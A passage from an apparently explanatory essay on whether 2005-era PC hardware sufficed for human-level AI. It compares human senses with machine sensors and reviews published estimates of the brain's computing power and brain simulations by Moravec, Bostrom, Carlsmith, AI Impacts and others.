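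The objection seems right about the limit, and Oppenheim and Magnasco partly anticipated it. They wrote that they were testing precision (how accurately someone can place a single known note), not resolution (whether someone can separate two overlapping notes). Similarly, a microscope user can track one bead to within nanometres but cannot separate two beads closer together than a wavelength of light.

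The experiment's implications for the brain are less clear. *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023) accepts that hearing beats the limit and explains that the limit applies only to linear analysis. Thekkadath and Spanner reply that their method is linear. But picking the peaks in its output is a non-linear step, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

A microphone only has to record the wave, and a program can then analyse it in any way, linear or not, so none of this counts against microphones. *Minimal Bounds on Nonlinearity in Auditory Processing* (2013) reports a follow-up experiment in which people judged timing less well when the researchers reversed a note, so that it swelled slowly and stopped suddenly. Human hearing is more specialised in this respect than a microphone, which records both versions equally well.

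### Touch

Touch is harder to compare, because its sensors cover the whole body. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display layouts by continuous mapping* cites estimates of the number of touch fibres, the nerve fibres that carry signals from the skin:

| Part of the body | Touch fibres per square centimetre |
|---|---|
| Fingertips | up to 241 |
| Palm | 58 |
| Arms | 13 |
| Legs | 10 |
| Trunk | 9 |

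Textbooks usually give one hand about 17,000 touch fibres. An adult has roughly 18,000 square centimetres of skin, so at 10 fibres per square centimetre the body would have 180,000. The extra fibres in the hands and face raise the total to perhaps 200,000, a fifth of the number in one optic nerve.

A PC could have handled that much data from a hand. If 17,000 sensors each sent one byte a thousand times per second, the total would be 17 MB/s, well within the reference PC's memory bandwidth of 6 GB/s. It was harder to make a soft, durable skin with thousands of sensors and wire them up. The reference PC's nearest equivalents to skin were its keyboard and mouse. A laptop's touchpad could locate a finger, but couldn't detect whether an object was rough or about to slip.

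A robot might not need as many sensors as a hand has fibres. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents* found that for two of the main types of fibre, information about a touch rises with the number of fibres and then levels off. Adding more fibres of a third type, which responds to vibration, made almost no difference in the situations studied, though it might in others.

Counting sensors also misses what people learn by moving their fingers. Skedung and colleagues (2013) found that people stroking finely wrinkled surfaces could distinguish wrinkles as little as about 10 nanometres high. Nerve fibres in the fingertip are about 0.6 millimetres apart, so nobody could feel such wrinkles as a pattern pressed into still skin. The researchers linked people's judgements to friction and to the spacing of the wrinkles. The review *Experimental protocols used in tactile perception of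 materials* likewise describes touch as combining signals from the skin with signals about movement and force from the muscles and joints.

Cameras, which were already on sale in 2005, later became part of the solution to the sensor problem. In 2009, Johnson and Adelson at MIT described GelSight, a sensor in which a camera films the inside of a soft, coated gel as an object presses into it. Companies now sell robot fingertips that work this way. An $80 webcam with a suitable lens, filming a patch of gel 2 centimetres wide, would have about 100,000 pixels per square centimetre, over 400 times the density of touch fibres in a fingertip.

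But at 30 pictures per second, the webcam would miss most vibrations, including those well above 100 hertz, to which some touch fibres respond best. A cheap microphone against the gel could pick those up. So for a single fingertip, arguably all that was missing was a good design. The same approach wouldn't work for a whole skin, because nobody can put a webcam behind every few square centimetres of a robot.

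### Limb position

Even with their eyes closed, people know where their arms and legs are, mainly from sensors in their muscles and tendons. This sense is easy to fool. *How our body influences our perception of the world* reports that vibrating a tendon makes people feel that the limb is somewhere else.

By 2005, machines were good at sensing the positions of their joints. Industrial robots measured each joint's angle with an encoder, typically a marked disc and a light sensor, and a ball mouse used a cruder one. An encoder with 4,096 positions per turn measures angles to within 0.09 degrees, which is about a millimetre at the end of a 70-centimetre arm. Bending and loose gears add to the error. The reference PC had no limbs, but joint sensors would have been among the easier parts to buy.

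### Smell

In 2014, Bushdid and colleagues claimed that people can distinguish at least a trillion odours. They mixed 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a set of 128 and tested how much two mixtures could overlap before people could no longer tell them apart. They used the results to calculate how many mixtures people could distinguish.

Gerkin and Castro (2015) showed in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown* that the same data could produce almost any answer, including numbers tens of orders of magnitude larger or smaller. They also pointed out that the formula gives an upper bound, so at best the calculation supported "at most a trillion". Similarly, dividing the volume of a crate by the volume of a ball gives a number of balls that the crate cannot exceed, but it may hold far fewer.

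Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, also blamed the mathematical method and compared smell with colour vision. The eye reduces light to three numbers, so many different mixtures of wavelengths look identical. Smell has far more types of receptor, about 400, but nobody knows how many independent dimensions people perceive, so nobody can calculate how many odours they can distinguish.

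Even though the estimate failed, the human nose still outdid the PC, which had no sense of smell. Electronic noses were on sale, however. The handheld Cyranose 320 had 32 sensors whose electrical resistance changed when they absorbed vapours, and users trained it to recognise particular smells, such as spoiled food. A cheap household alarm could detect carbon monoxide, which people can't smell at any concentration. Machines could therefore outperform the nose at specific tasks, but none was as versatile.

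### Which senses intelligence needs

A PC with a webcam and a microphone did not match the human senses, because it lacked senses such as touch and smell. This matters less to whether its sensors were sufficient for Bostrom's argument, which requires them only to supply information to learn from.

Voss's examples of deaf, blind and paralysed people are good evidence that no single sense is essential for thinking, but weaker evidence that a machine could do without most of them at once. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing before she was two and became a writer, but she learned language through touch, the sense a PC lacked. The people in these examples also had brains shaped by millions of years of evolution in bodies with all the senses, while a program might have to learn more from its own experience.

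Manual skill is a stronger argument for the value of touch. Buttons, for example, are hard to fasten with numb fingers. To hold a glass, a person has to grip it hard enough to stop it slipping but not so hard that it breaks, and the force needed to stop it slipping depends on its friction against the skin. *Rapid change of friction causes the illusion of touching a receding surface* calls the perception of friction central to controlling a grasp. A camera often can't see the point of contact because the fingers block its view.

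Still, sight can replace some of what touch provides. Surgeons using the da Vinci surgical robot, on sale since about 2000, learned to sew tissue by watching it on a screen, though they could feel almost no force from the instruments. Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and limb position below the neck after an illness at 19. His thinking was unaffected, and he taught himself to walk and use his hands again by watching them closely. But he had already spent 19 years learning how objects feel, so his case doesn't show whether a machine could learn the same skills without ever having had touch.

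## Estimating the brain's computation and comparing processors with it

The reference PC could sustain about 5 billion FLOP/s. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to more than 10²¹ operations per second, because nobody knows how much of what neurons do counts as computation. The PC fell short of all these estimates, but the fastest supercomputer of 2005 exceeded some of them, including Moravec's.

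### Counting signals

The most common method, which Bats used, is to multiply the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and the firing rate, then decide how many operations each signal is worth. Bostrom, Hall and Kurzweil also used it, as did Carlsmith (2020) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Firings per second | Operations per signal | Product |
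|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 10¹¹ | 5,000 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hall | 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹¹ | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹¹ | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

Bostrom rounded his product to 10¹⁷. Hall, in his article for the Foresight Institute, reached the same figure using twice as many synapses but one operation per signal instead of five. He then divided by ten to get 10¹⁶, because all his inputs were maximums and the brain, like other organs, doesn't always run at full capacity. The two published estimates therefore differ only because of this last step, which was a rough guess.

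Bostrom's factor of five is also doubtful. He assumed that each signal carries 5 bits and counted each bit as one operation, but a 5-bit signal could take one operation or a thousand to handle.

The firing rate makes a much bigger difference. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith found good evidence that they average far less. The best evidence is the brain's energy supply, since every pulse uses energy. He cites Peter Lennie's 2003 calculation that neurons in the cortex fire about 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrodes also tend to pick up the busiest cells, so recordings overstate the average. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 firing per second. At a rate of 1, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and Hall's, before the division by ten, to 10¹⁵.

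Carlsmith's high end is still 10¹⁷ because he allowed up to 100 operations per signal, compared with one at the low end. An arriving signal raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can represent this with a single addition. A more faithful model would follow how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimated would take 40 FLOPs. The figure of 100 covers this and leaves room for details Carlsmith might have missed.

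Kurzweil's 1999 inputs are the same ones Bats used. According to Grace, Kurzweil estimated in his 2005 book that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce human intelligence. He allowed 10¹⁹, or about 1,000 calculations per signal, for a copy detailed enough to preserve someone's personality. AI Impacts reports in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s, and that he thought the software would be ready in time because knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of software progress with that of hardware.

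### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec scaled up from one part of the brain instead of counting signals. He looked for a part whose job a computer could already do and measured how much computation the computer needed. He chose the retina, which is brain tissue that scientists understand unusually well. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. In Moravec's experience, a robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.

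100 instructions × 1 million patches × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second

The brain's volume is about 100,000 times the retina's, so he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

Most of the uncertainty lies in that last multiplication. Carlsmith cites measurements that put the retina's volume at about 0.4 cubic centimetres, much larger than Moravec thought. The brain would then be only about 4,000 times the retina's size, which would reduce the estimate to 4 × 10¹². Scaling by the number of neurons gives 10¹² to 10¹³, depending on whether one counts the light receptors, and scaling by synapses gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Moravec preferred volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has studied what it would take to simulate a brain, replied that retinal and brain tissue are too different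 to compare by volume and preferred to count neurons.

Moravec's figure of a billion for the retina itself may be too low. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adjusts to changes in brightness. Carlsmith roughly estimated the computation needed for a whole human retina from two neural networks trained to predict how the retina's output cells fire when an animal sees natural scenes. He got 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

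But these networks have a harder task than a robot's vision program, which only has to find edges. They have to predict the signals of particular cells, including any quirks that don't affect what the animal sees. Moravec's comparison seems more relevant to what a machine needs in order to see, even if his list of the retina's functions was too short.

Kurzweil got similar results from other parts of the brain. He estimated 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain based on Lloyd Watts's programs for locating sounds. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement, needed 10⁸ calculations per second. That is 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 100 billion neurons.

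Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would have. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a figure of 10¹⁶ instructions per second for the brain would fit the result equally well if Kasparov had applied a three-thousandth.

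### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The first, which he gave the most weight, models the brain's mechanisms, including the signals between neurons. The second scales up from an estimate for one part of the brain, as Moravec did. The third uses the brain's energy supply, and the fourth uses its internal communication.

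Signals at synapses are only part of that calculation, because each neuron also has to "decide" when to fire. Neurons are thousands of times less numerous than synapses, so this might look negligible. But a synapse needs attention only when a signal arrives, perhaps once a second, while a program may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second or more. The cost depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

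- A very simple rule like those in artificial neural networks, applied 100 times a second, takes about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain.
- A model by the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how electrically charged atoms flow through a neuron's outer membrane, take 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

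Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley equations were probably more detailed than necessary. He expected learning to add little computation, because many of the changes involved are slow, and several experts told him it would roughly double the computation required. His overall range was again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The range depends heavily on the assumption that idle synapses require no computation. A program that had to update all 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

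Within his range, Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The minimum could be lower than the amount that would be enough. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it contains 100,000, that many are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. He also warns that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

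The energy method gives only an upper limit, and the brain may well operate far below it. The physicist Rolf Landauer (not the psychologist who studied memory) showed that erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and put the limit at 1.6 × 10²².

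### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

A large computer often spends more time moving information around than calculating with it, and the brain may have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains and computers by how fast they pass messages internally. TEPS stands for "traversed edges per second". In the standard test, a computer searches a huge random network by following the links from point to point, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. For the brain, the equivalent is the number of synapses that pass on a signal each second:

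(1.8 to 3.2) × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 signals per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best computer on this test in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top.

AI Impacts sees this as a fairly independent check on the estimates based on arithmetic. It avoids the hard question of how many operations a signal is equivalent to. But it still multiplies the number of synapses by a firing rate, so an error in either would affect both kinds of estimate. It also assumes that following a link in a computer's memory is equivalent to a signal crossing a synapse. The test networks are much sparser than the brain, with about 32 links per point compared with several thousand per neuron.

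To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared a few computers and found that they managed about 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain would match a computer of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is much higher than most of Carlsmith's range, although both estimates start from nearly the same number of signals. They differ because the computers could do nearly 600 FLOPs in the time they took to follow one link. The converted figure is therefore the size of supercomputer needed to pass messages as fast as a brain, and most of that machine's arithmetic capacity might go unused.

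### The case for much higher figures

All these estimates treat a neuron as a fairly simple device that adds up its inputs. Many neuroscientists think it does more. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, which are branches that spread out from the cell body. Signals arriving close together on one branch can set off a pulse there, so each branch might work like a small processor. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers took such processes into account in 2015 and estimated the brain's computation at 10²¹ FLOP/s.

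In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. A seven-layer network did this very accurately. It had 1,278 inputs and 128 units per layer, and it needed about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond. Carlsmith calculated that this amounts to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain. On this estimate, it would take four reference PCs to match a single neuron.

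When the researchers removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. This suggests that the complexity comes from something specific in the cell, not just from the simulation's level of detail.

Even so, the network's size is weak evidence about the brain's computing power, because it also depends on how efficiently the network imitates a neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might work, and in 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues designed an artificial neuron that matched the same simulation with about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. If each of those numbers is used in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the total for the brain is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, over a thousand times lower than the estimate from the larger network. Ido Aizenbud and colleagues have since reported that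 human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons, which raises the estimate, though it is unclear by how much.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason to expect that processing within a neuron's branches adds few FLOPs. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and computing whether the neuron fires takes perhaps 10 more. If the inputs instead arrive on 10 branches, and each branch needs a similar 10-FLOP computation, the total rises from 1,010 to only 1,120 FLOPs. The branches form a tree, so there can't be more of these 10-FLOP computations than there are inputs.

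The argument works if the program adds up every input at every step. It works less well with Carlsmith's method of counting only the signals that arrive, which takes less computation. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives about one signal per millisecond. If 100 branches each need a decision every millisecond, the decisions could take up to 1,000 times as much computation as the signals. Carlsmith said the dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions take.

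### The reference PC and BlueGene/L

On Hall's scale of exponents, where each point is a factor of ten, the reference PC rates 9.7 and BlueGene/L rates 14.4. The table counts one operation or instruction as one FLOP.

| Estimate for the brain | Rating | Reference PC | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, scaled by neurons (lowest) | 12 | short by a factor of 200 | ahead by a factor of 280 |
| Carlsmith, low end | 13 | short by 2,000 | ahead by 28 |
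| Moravec | 14 | short by 20,000 | ahead by 3 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 15 | short by 200,000 | short by 4 |
| Hall; Kurzweil | 16 | short by 2 million | short by 36 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 16 to 17.5 | short by 2 to 60 million | short by 36 to 1,100 |
| Bostrom; Carlsmith, high end | 17 | short by 20 million | short by 360 |
| Dettmers | 21 | short by 200 billion | short by 4 million |

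The PC falls far short of every estimate in the table. Even with a good graphics card, which has a peak of about 10¹¹ FLOP/s, it would reach only a tenth of the lowest estimate. At Hall's rate of progress, 2.5 points per decade, an $800 PC would reach Moravec's figure around 2022 and Hall's own around 2030.

BlueGene/L was fast enough by Moravec's estimate but had too little memory. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 TB, and the machine had 32 TB. Carlsmith warns that his own figures assume a computer with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy, so FLOP/s alone can't show that a particular machine would be sufficient.

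Hall's article also gives levels named after the people who favoured them. The "Kurzweil" level is 16, and the "Moravec" level is 13.5, the average of two of Moravec's estimates. The "Minsky" level is 11. Hall had no estimate by Minsky, but Minsky insisted that existing computers were adequate, so Hall set the level at the power of the best PCs of 2007. Those PCs therefore reach the Minsky level by definition, which is not evidence that they matched the brain. The same rule would have given a level of about 8 in 1997, when PCs ran at a little over 100 MIPS.

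### Bostrom's forecast

Bostrom forecast that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. He started from the fastest machine of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months. In his postscript of 30 October 2005, he gave BlueGene/L's speed as 260 trillion, 173 times faster than the 1997 machine. The forecast was right, and speeds had doubled about every 13 months over just under eight years, near the fast end of his assumed range.

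He expected supercomputers to reach his higher estimate between 2015 and 2024. Those dates fit his unrounded product of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ better than the 10¹⁷ he published. Carlsmith puts the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, so this forecast came true as well.

Both successes concern the speed of computers and don't show that either figure for the brain is correct. In the same 2005 postscript, Bostrom wrote that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

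### Simulating 100 billion neurons

In October 2005, Izhikevich reported that he had simulated a network of 100 billion model neurons, about the number most people then thought the human brain had, with almost 10¹⁵ synapses. Simulating one second of activity reportedly took 50 days on 27 processors. The network produced rhythms like those of a real brain, but it did not perform any task.

Fifty days is 4.3 million seconds, so running the network in real time would have taken 27 × 4.3 million, or about 117 million, of those processors. If each ran at 3 GHz, like the reference PC's processor, the total would be 3.5 × 10¹⁷ cycles per second. This is close to Izhikevich's estimate, which Carlsmith reports as a million processors at 384 GHz, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ cycles per second.

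Simulating the neurons can have taken very little of that time. At 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, one second of activity takes 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which 27 reference PCs could do in under three hours. The simulation was slow mainly because of the connections. Storing them would have taken 10,000 TB, far more memory than he had, so the program had to work out the wiring again at every step.

Later simulations ran on much better hardware. In 2024, Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation that ran on 14,012 graphics processors. It had up to 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which is still only about 560 synapses per neuron. The team used brain scans to set the connections between regions, and the simulation reproduced some of the activity seen in a resting brain. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle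 and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku, with about 9 million detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran slower than real time, even though Fugaku can perform more operations per second than Bostrom estimated for a human brain.

How many neurons a machine can handle depends mostly on how much detail the programmer includes.

| How the program represents a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Neurons one reference PC could run |
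|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate, averaged over large groups | 1,000 | 5 million |
| Izhikevich's model | 13,000 | 400,000 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 4,000 |
| Blue Brain project | 2.3 billion | 2 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 20 billion | a quarter of one |

Blue Brain, a Swiss project that began in 2005, planned to simulate 10,000 highly detailed neurons in real time on a machine of 22.8 trillion FLOP/s. Bostrom scaled this up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. That is right for about 10 billion neurons, but with the 100 billion he used elsewhere it should be 2 × 10²⁰. Sandberg and Bostrom later estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s as a network of simple firing neurons, 10²² with the electrical behaviour of each cell, 10²⁵ with its chemistry, and 10⁴³ at the level of single molecules.

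### Why simulating a brain costs more than matching it

None of these figures measures the computation needed to do what a brain does. Simulating a computer chip shows the difference, because we know exactly what a chip can do. The V100, a graphics processor from the late 2010s, has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times the 10¹⁴ or so that it actually performs.

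Carlsmith also describes a real simulation of this kind. Enthusiasts modelled the 6502, a simple 1970s processor that ran at about a million cycles per second, transistor by transistor. On a computer running at about a billion cycles per second, the simulated chip ran at 1,000 cycles per second, a thousand times slower than the original. An ordinary program that does the same calculations as a 6502 would have run far faster than the old chip, because it doesn't need to simulate the transistors.

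The same applies to neurons. A brain has to grow from a single cell, repair itself and work with slow, unreliable parts, and a detailed simulation reproduces all the resulting complications. Some of these may matter for thinking, but a simulation built without knowing which ones has to spend computation on all of them. Predicting a system can also take much more computation than the system could be used to perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work.

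A simulated brain that could hold a conversation or learn a trade would still be useful evidence, because its FLOP/s would be an upper limit on what those abilities require. Bostrom made this point about Blue Brain, which ended in 2024 without simulating a whole human brain. A simulation that can't do these things sets no such limit, because it may leave out something essential even if it is too detailed in other respects.

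Computing power has often not been the obstacle to simulating small animals' nervous systems. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. The reference PC could have simulated all 302 in real time using the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with plenty of speed to spare. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong the connections are or what each neuron does with its inputs.

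Fruit flies are a more encouraging example. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fly's brain with more than 125,000 very simple neurons, wired according to a new map of about 50 million synapses. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons would respond and help to start feeding. By the figures above, the reference PC should have been able to run a network of that size in roughly real time, and the connections would have fitted in 1 GB of memory, but researchers in 2005 didn't have the map.

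## Arguments that intelligence needs far less computation than the brain performs

The reference PC fell short of every estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of at least 200. The writers who thought existing hardware was good enough could accept this gap because they believed a well-designed program could be intelligent with far less computation than the brain performs.

### Arithmetic, parallel working and slow vision programs

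In his article for the Lifeboat Foundation, Keith Curtis argued that the computers of the time were already fast enough. He first pointed out that a computer can add two nine-digit numbers a billion times in a second, while a person doing one such sum per second in their head would need 30 years.

Those figures are right, but brains are very bad at addition. Moravec put a person's general calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, and the same person's brain at 100 million MIPS. If addition were the test, hardware would also have been sufficient far too early. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, did about 5,000 additions per second, so by Curtis's measure it already equalled 5,000 people.

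A better argument starts from the brain's weakness at arithmetic. Aspden (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, suggested that people are slow at mathematics and planning because they do them with mechanisms that evolved for something else. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes a similar point about chess from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He said that chess seems to use all of a player's intelligence, yet a program with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can beat people. He thought that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. These points make it more plausible that a program could do abstract work with little computation. They apply much less to sight and movement, which brains do well.

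Curtis also argued that parallel processing affects only speed. The brain's neurons all work at once and a simple processor does one thing at a time, but both can reach the same result. McCarthy agreed that "parallelism itself presents no advantages". This is true of what a computer can compute, given enough memory and time. But if a program had to do as much work as the brain, and Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is right, the reference PC would need about five hours for each second of thought and about 400,000 years for a 20-year upbringing.

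Curtis gave the example of a 1 GHz processor that performs 1,000 operations on each of a million pieces of data in one second. That is a billion operations, the same number that Moravec estimated for a single retina. By that estimate, a processor matching one retina would have no capacity left for the rest of the brain.

Aspden argued that a computer's speed more than makes up for its smaller number of parts. A desktop processor has 10⁹ transistors, five orders of magnitude fewer than the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. But transistors switch about three billion times a second and neurons fire about a thousand times, an advantage of six orders of magnitude. He concluded that a cheap desktop could do what the brain does ten times faster. This wrongly assumes that a transistor does useful work every time it switches. A four-core desktop chip of 2012 had a peak of roughly 100 billion FLOP/s. A billion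 transistors can switch 3 × 10¹⁸ times a second, or about 30 million times for each operation the chip completed.

Curtis's best argument was that no one had shown robust computer vision software "running at any speed, on any sized image". If slow hardware had been the only obstacle, someone could have written a program that took a day to recognise what was in a picture. He added that researchers could reduce the work by using smaller pictures, or fewer per second. In his view the raw image takes the most processing, because each later step has less data to handle.

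The visual system seems to do more work on the retina's output than on the raw image, even though the output contains less data. The retina, which processes the raw image, is thousands of times smaller than the brain. The visual cortex, which processes the retina's output, makes up about 18% of the whole cortex, according to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*.

The lack of even a slow program is harder to dismiss, and McCarthy had raised it three decades earlier. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole million-pixel image. The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, took 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program does not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture.

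McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He calculated from Moravec's own figures that the PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer model would need only nine hours. So if brute force was enough for vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. Nobody had done so, which is good evidence that researchers in 1976 didn't know how to write the program for any computer.

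A faster computer could still have helped them find out. At 44 hours per picture, testing one version of a program on 1,000 pictures takes five years. Moravec had argued that more power would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment, instead of looking for methods that need little computation "even where there is no evidence that they exist". Speed matters even more for programs that learn from examples, because they have to process the examples many times before they become useful. Curtis was right that the program was missing, but he didn't account for the computation needed to find it.

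### What McCarthy and Minsky wrote

In 2007 McCarthy thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, and he had held the same view at the time. In his 1976 comments he thought that "present computers well enough programmed" could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision. He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase Moravec wanted. These views are compatible because he was defending the hardware as sufficient to run a finished program, and developing one could require much more.

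McCarthy argued in 2007 that if a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its programmers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, and he expected programs built on a better understanding of the game to need far less computation.

Chess programs have largely proved him right. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining about 8 million positions a second on a PC. The 2007 revision of McCarthy's article still put the requirement at 200 million. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 won nine of its ten games at a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue.

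The board game Go supports this argument less well. McCarthy called the weakness of Go programs "scandalous" and thought they lacked people's ability to divide a position into parts and analyse each one. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, relied instead on neural networks that had learned from millions of positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Both programs needed new ideas, but those ideas only worked with a lot of computation.

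Hall reports Minsky's opinion second-hand, but Minsky had published much the same view himself. Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "SMART MACHINES"*, called computers "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", provided people could describe the minds clearly enough for programmers. A PC then ran at around 100 MIPS, about a fiftieth of the reference PC's speed.

Minsky's evidence came from the robots with cameras and arms that he and Seymour Papert began building in the 1960s. One researcher tried to recognise objects by their edges, but some edges were hidden or too faint, and others were surface decoration. Another researcher tried textures and shading. Each method worked only some of the time. Minsky concluded that a mind needs many methods and a way of switching between them, just as people can recognise a friend by face, voice or walk. He still held this view in a 2010 PBS interview,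 *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, where he said that intelligence wouldn't emerge "without a good architecture" and complained that each researcher was promoting a single method.

The robots' failures fit Minsky's explanation, but slow computers could have contributed. Running ten methods on every picture takes about ten times as much computation as running one, and researchers in the 1960s had computers that ran at less than 1 MIPS. Neither the chapter nor the interview contains an estimate of how much computation such a collection of methods would need.

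### Simulating a calculator to multiply two numbers

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a more careful case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He thinks that simulating neurons is a wasteful way to get intelligence, just as simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator is a wasteful way to multiply two numbers. This analogy resembles Carlsmith's example of the 6502.

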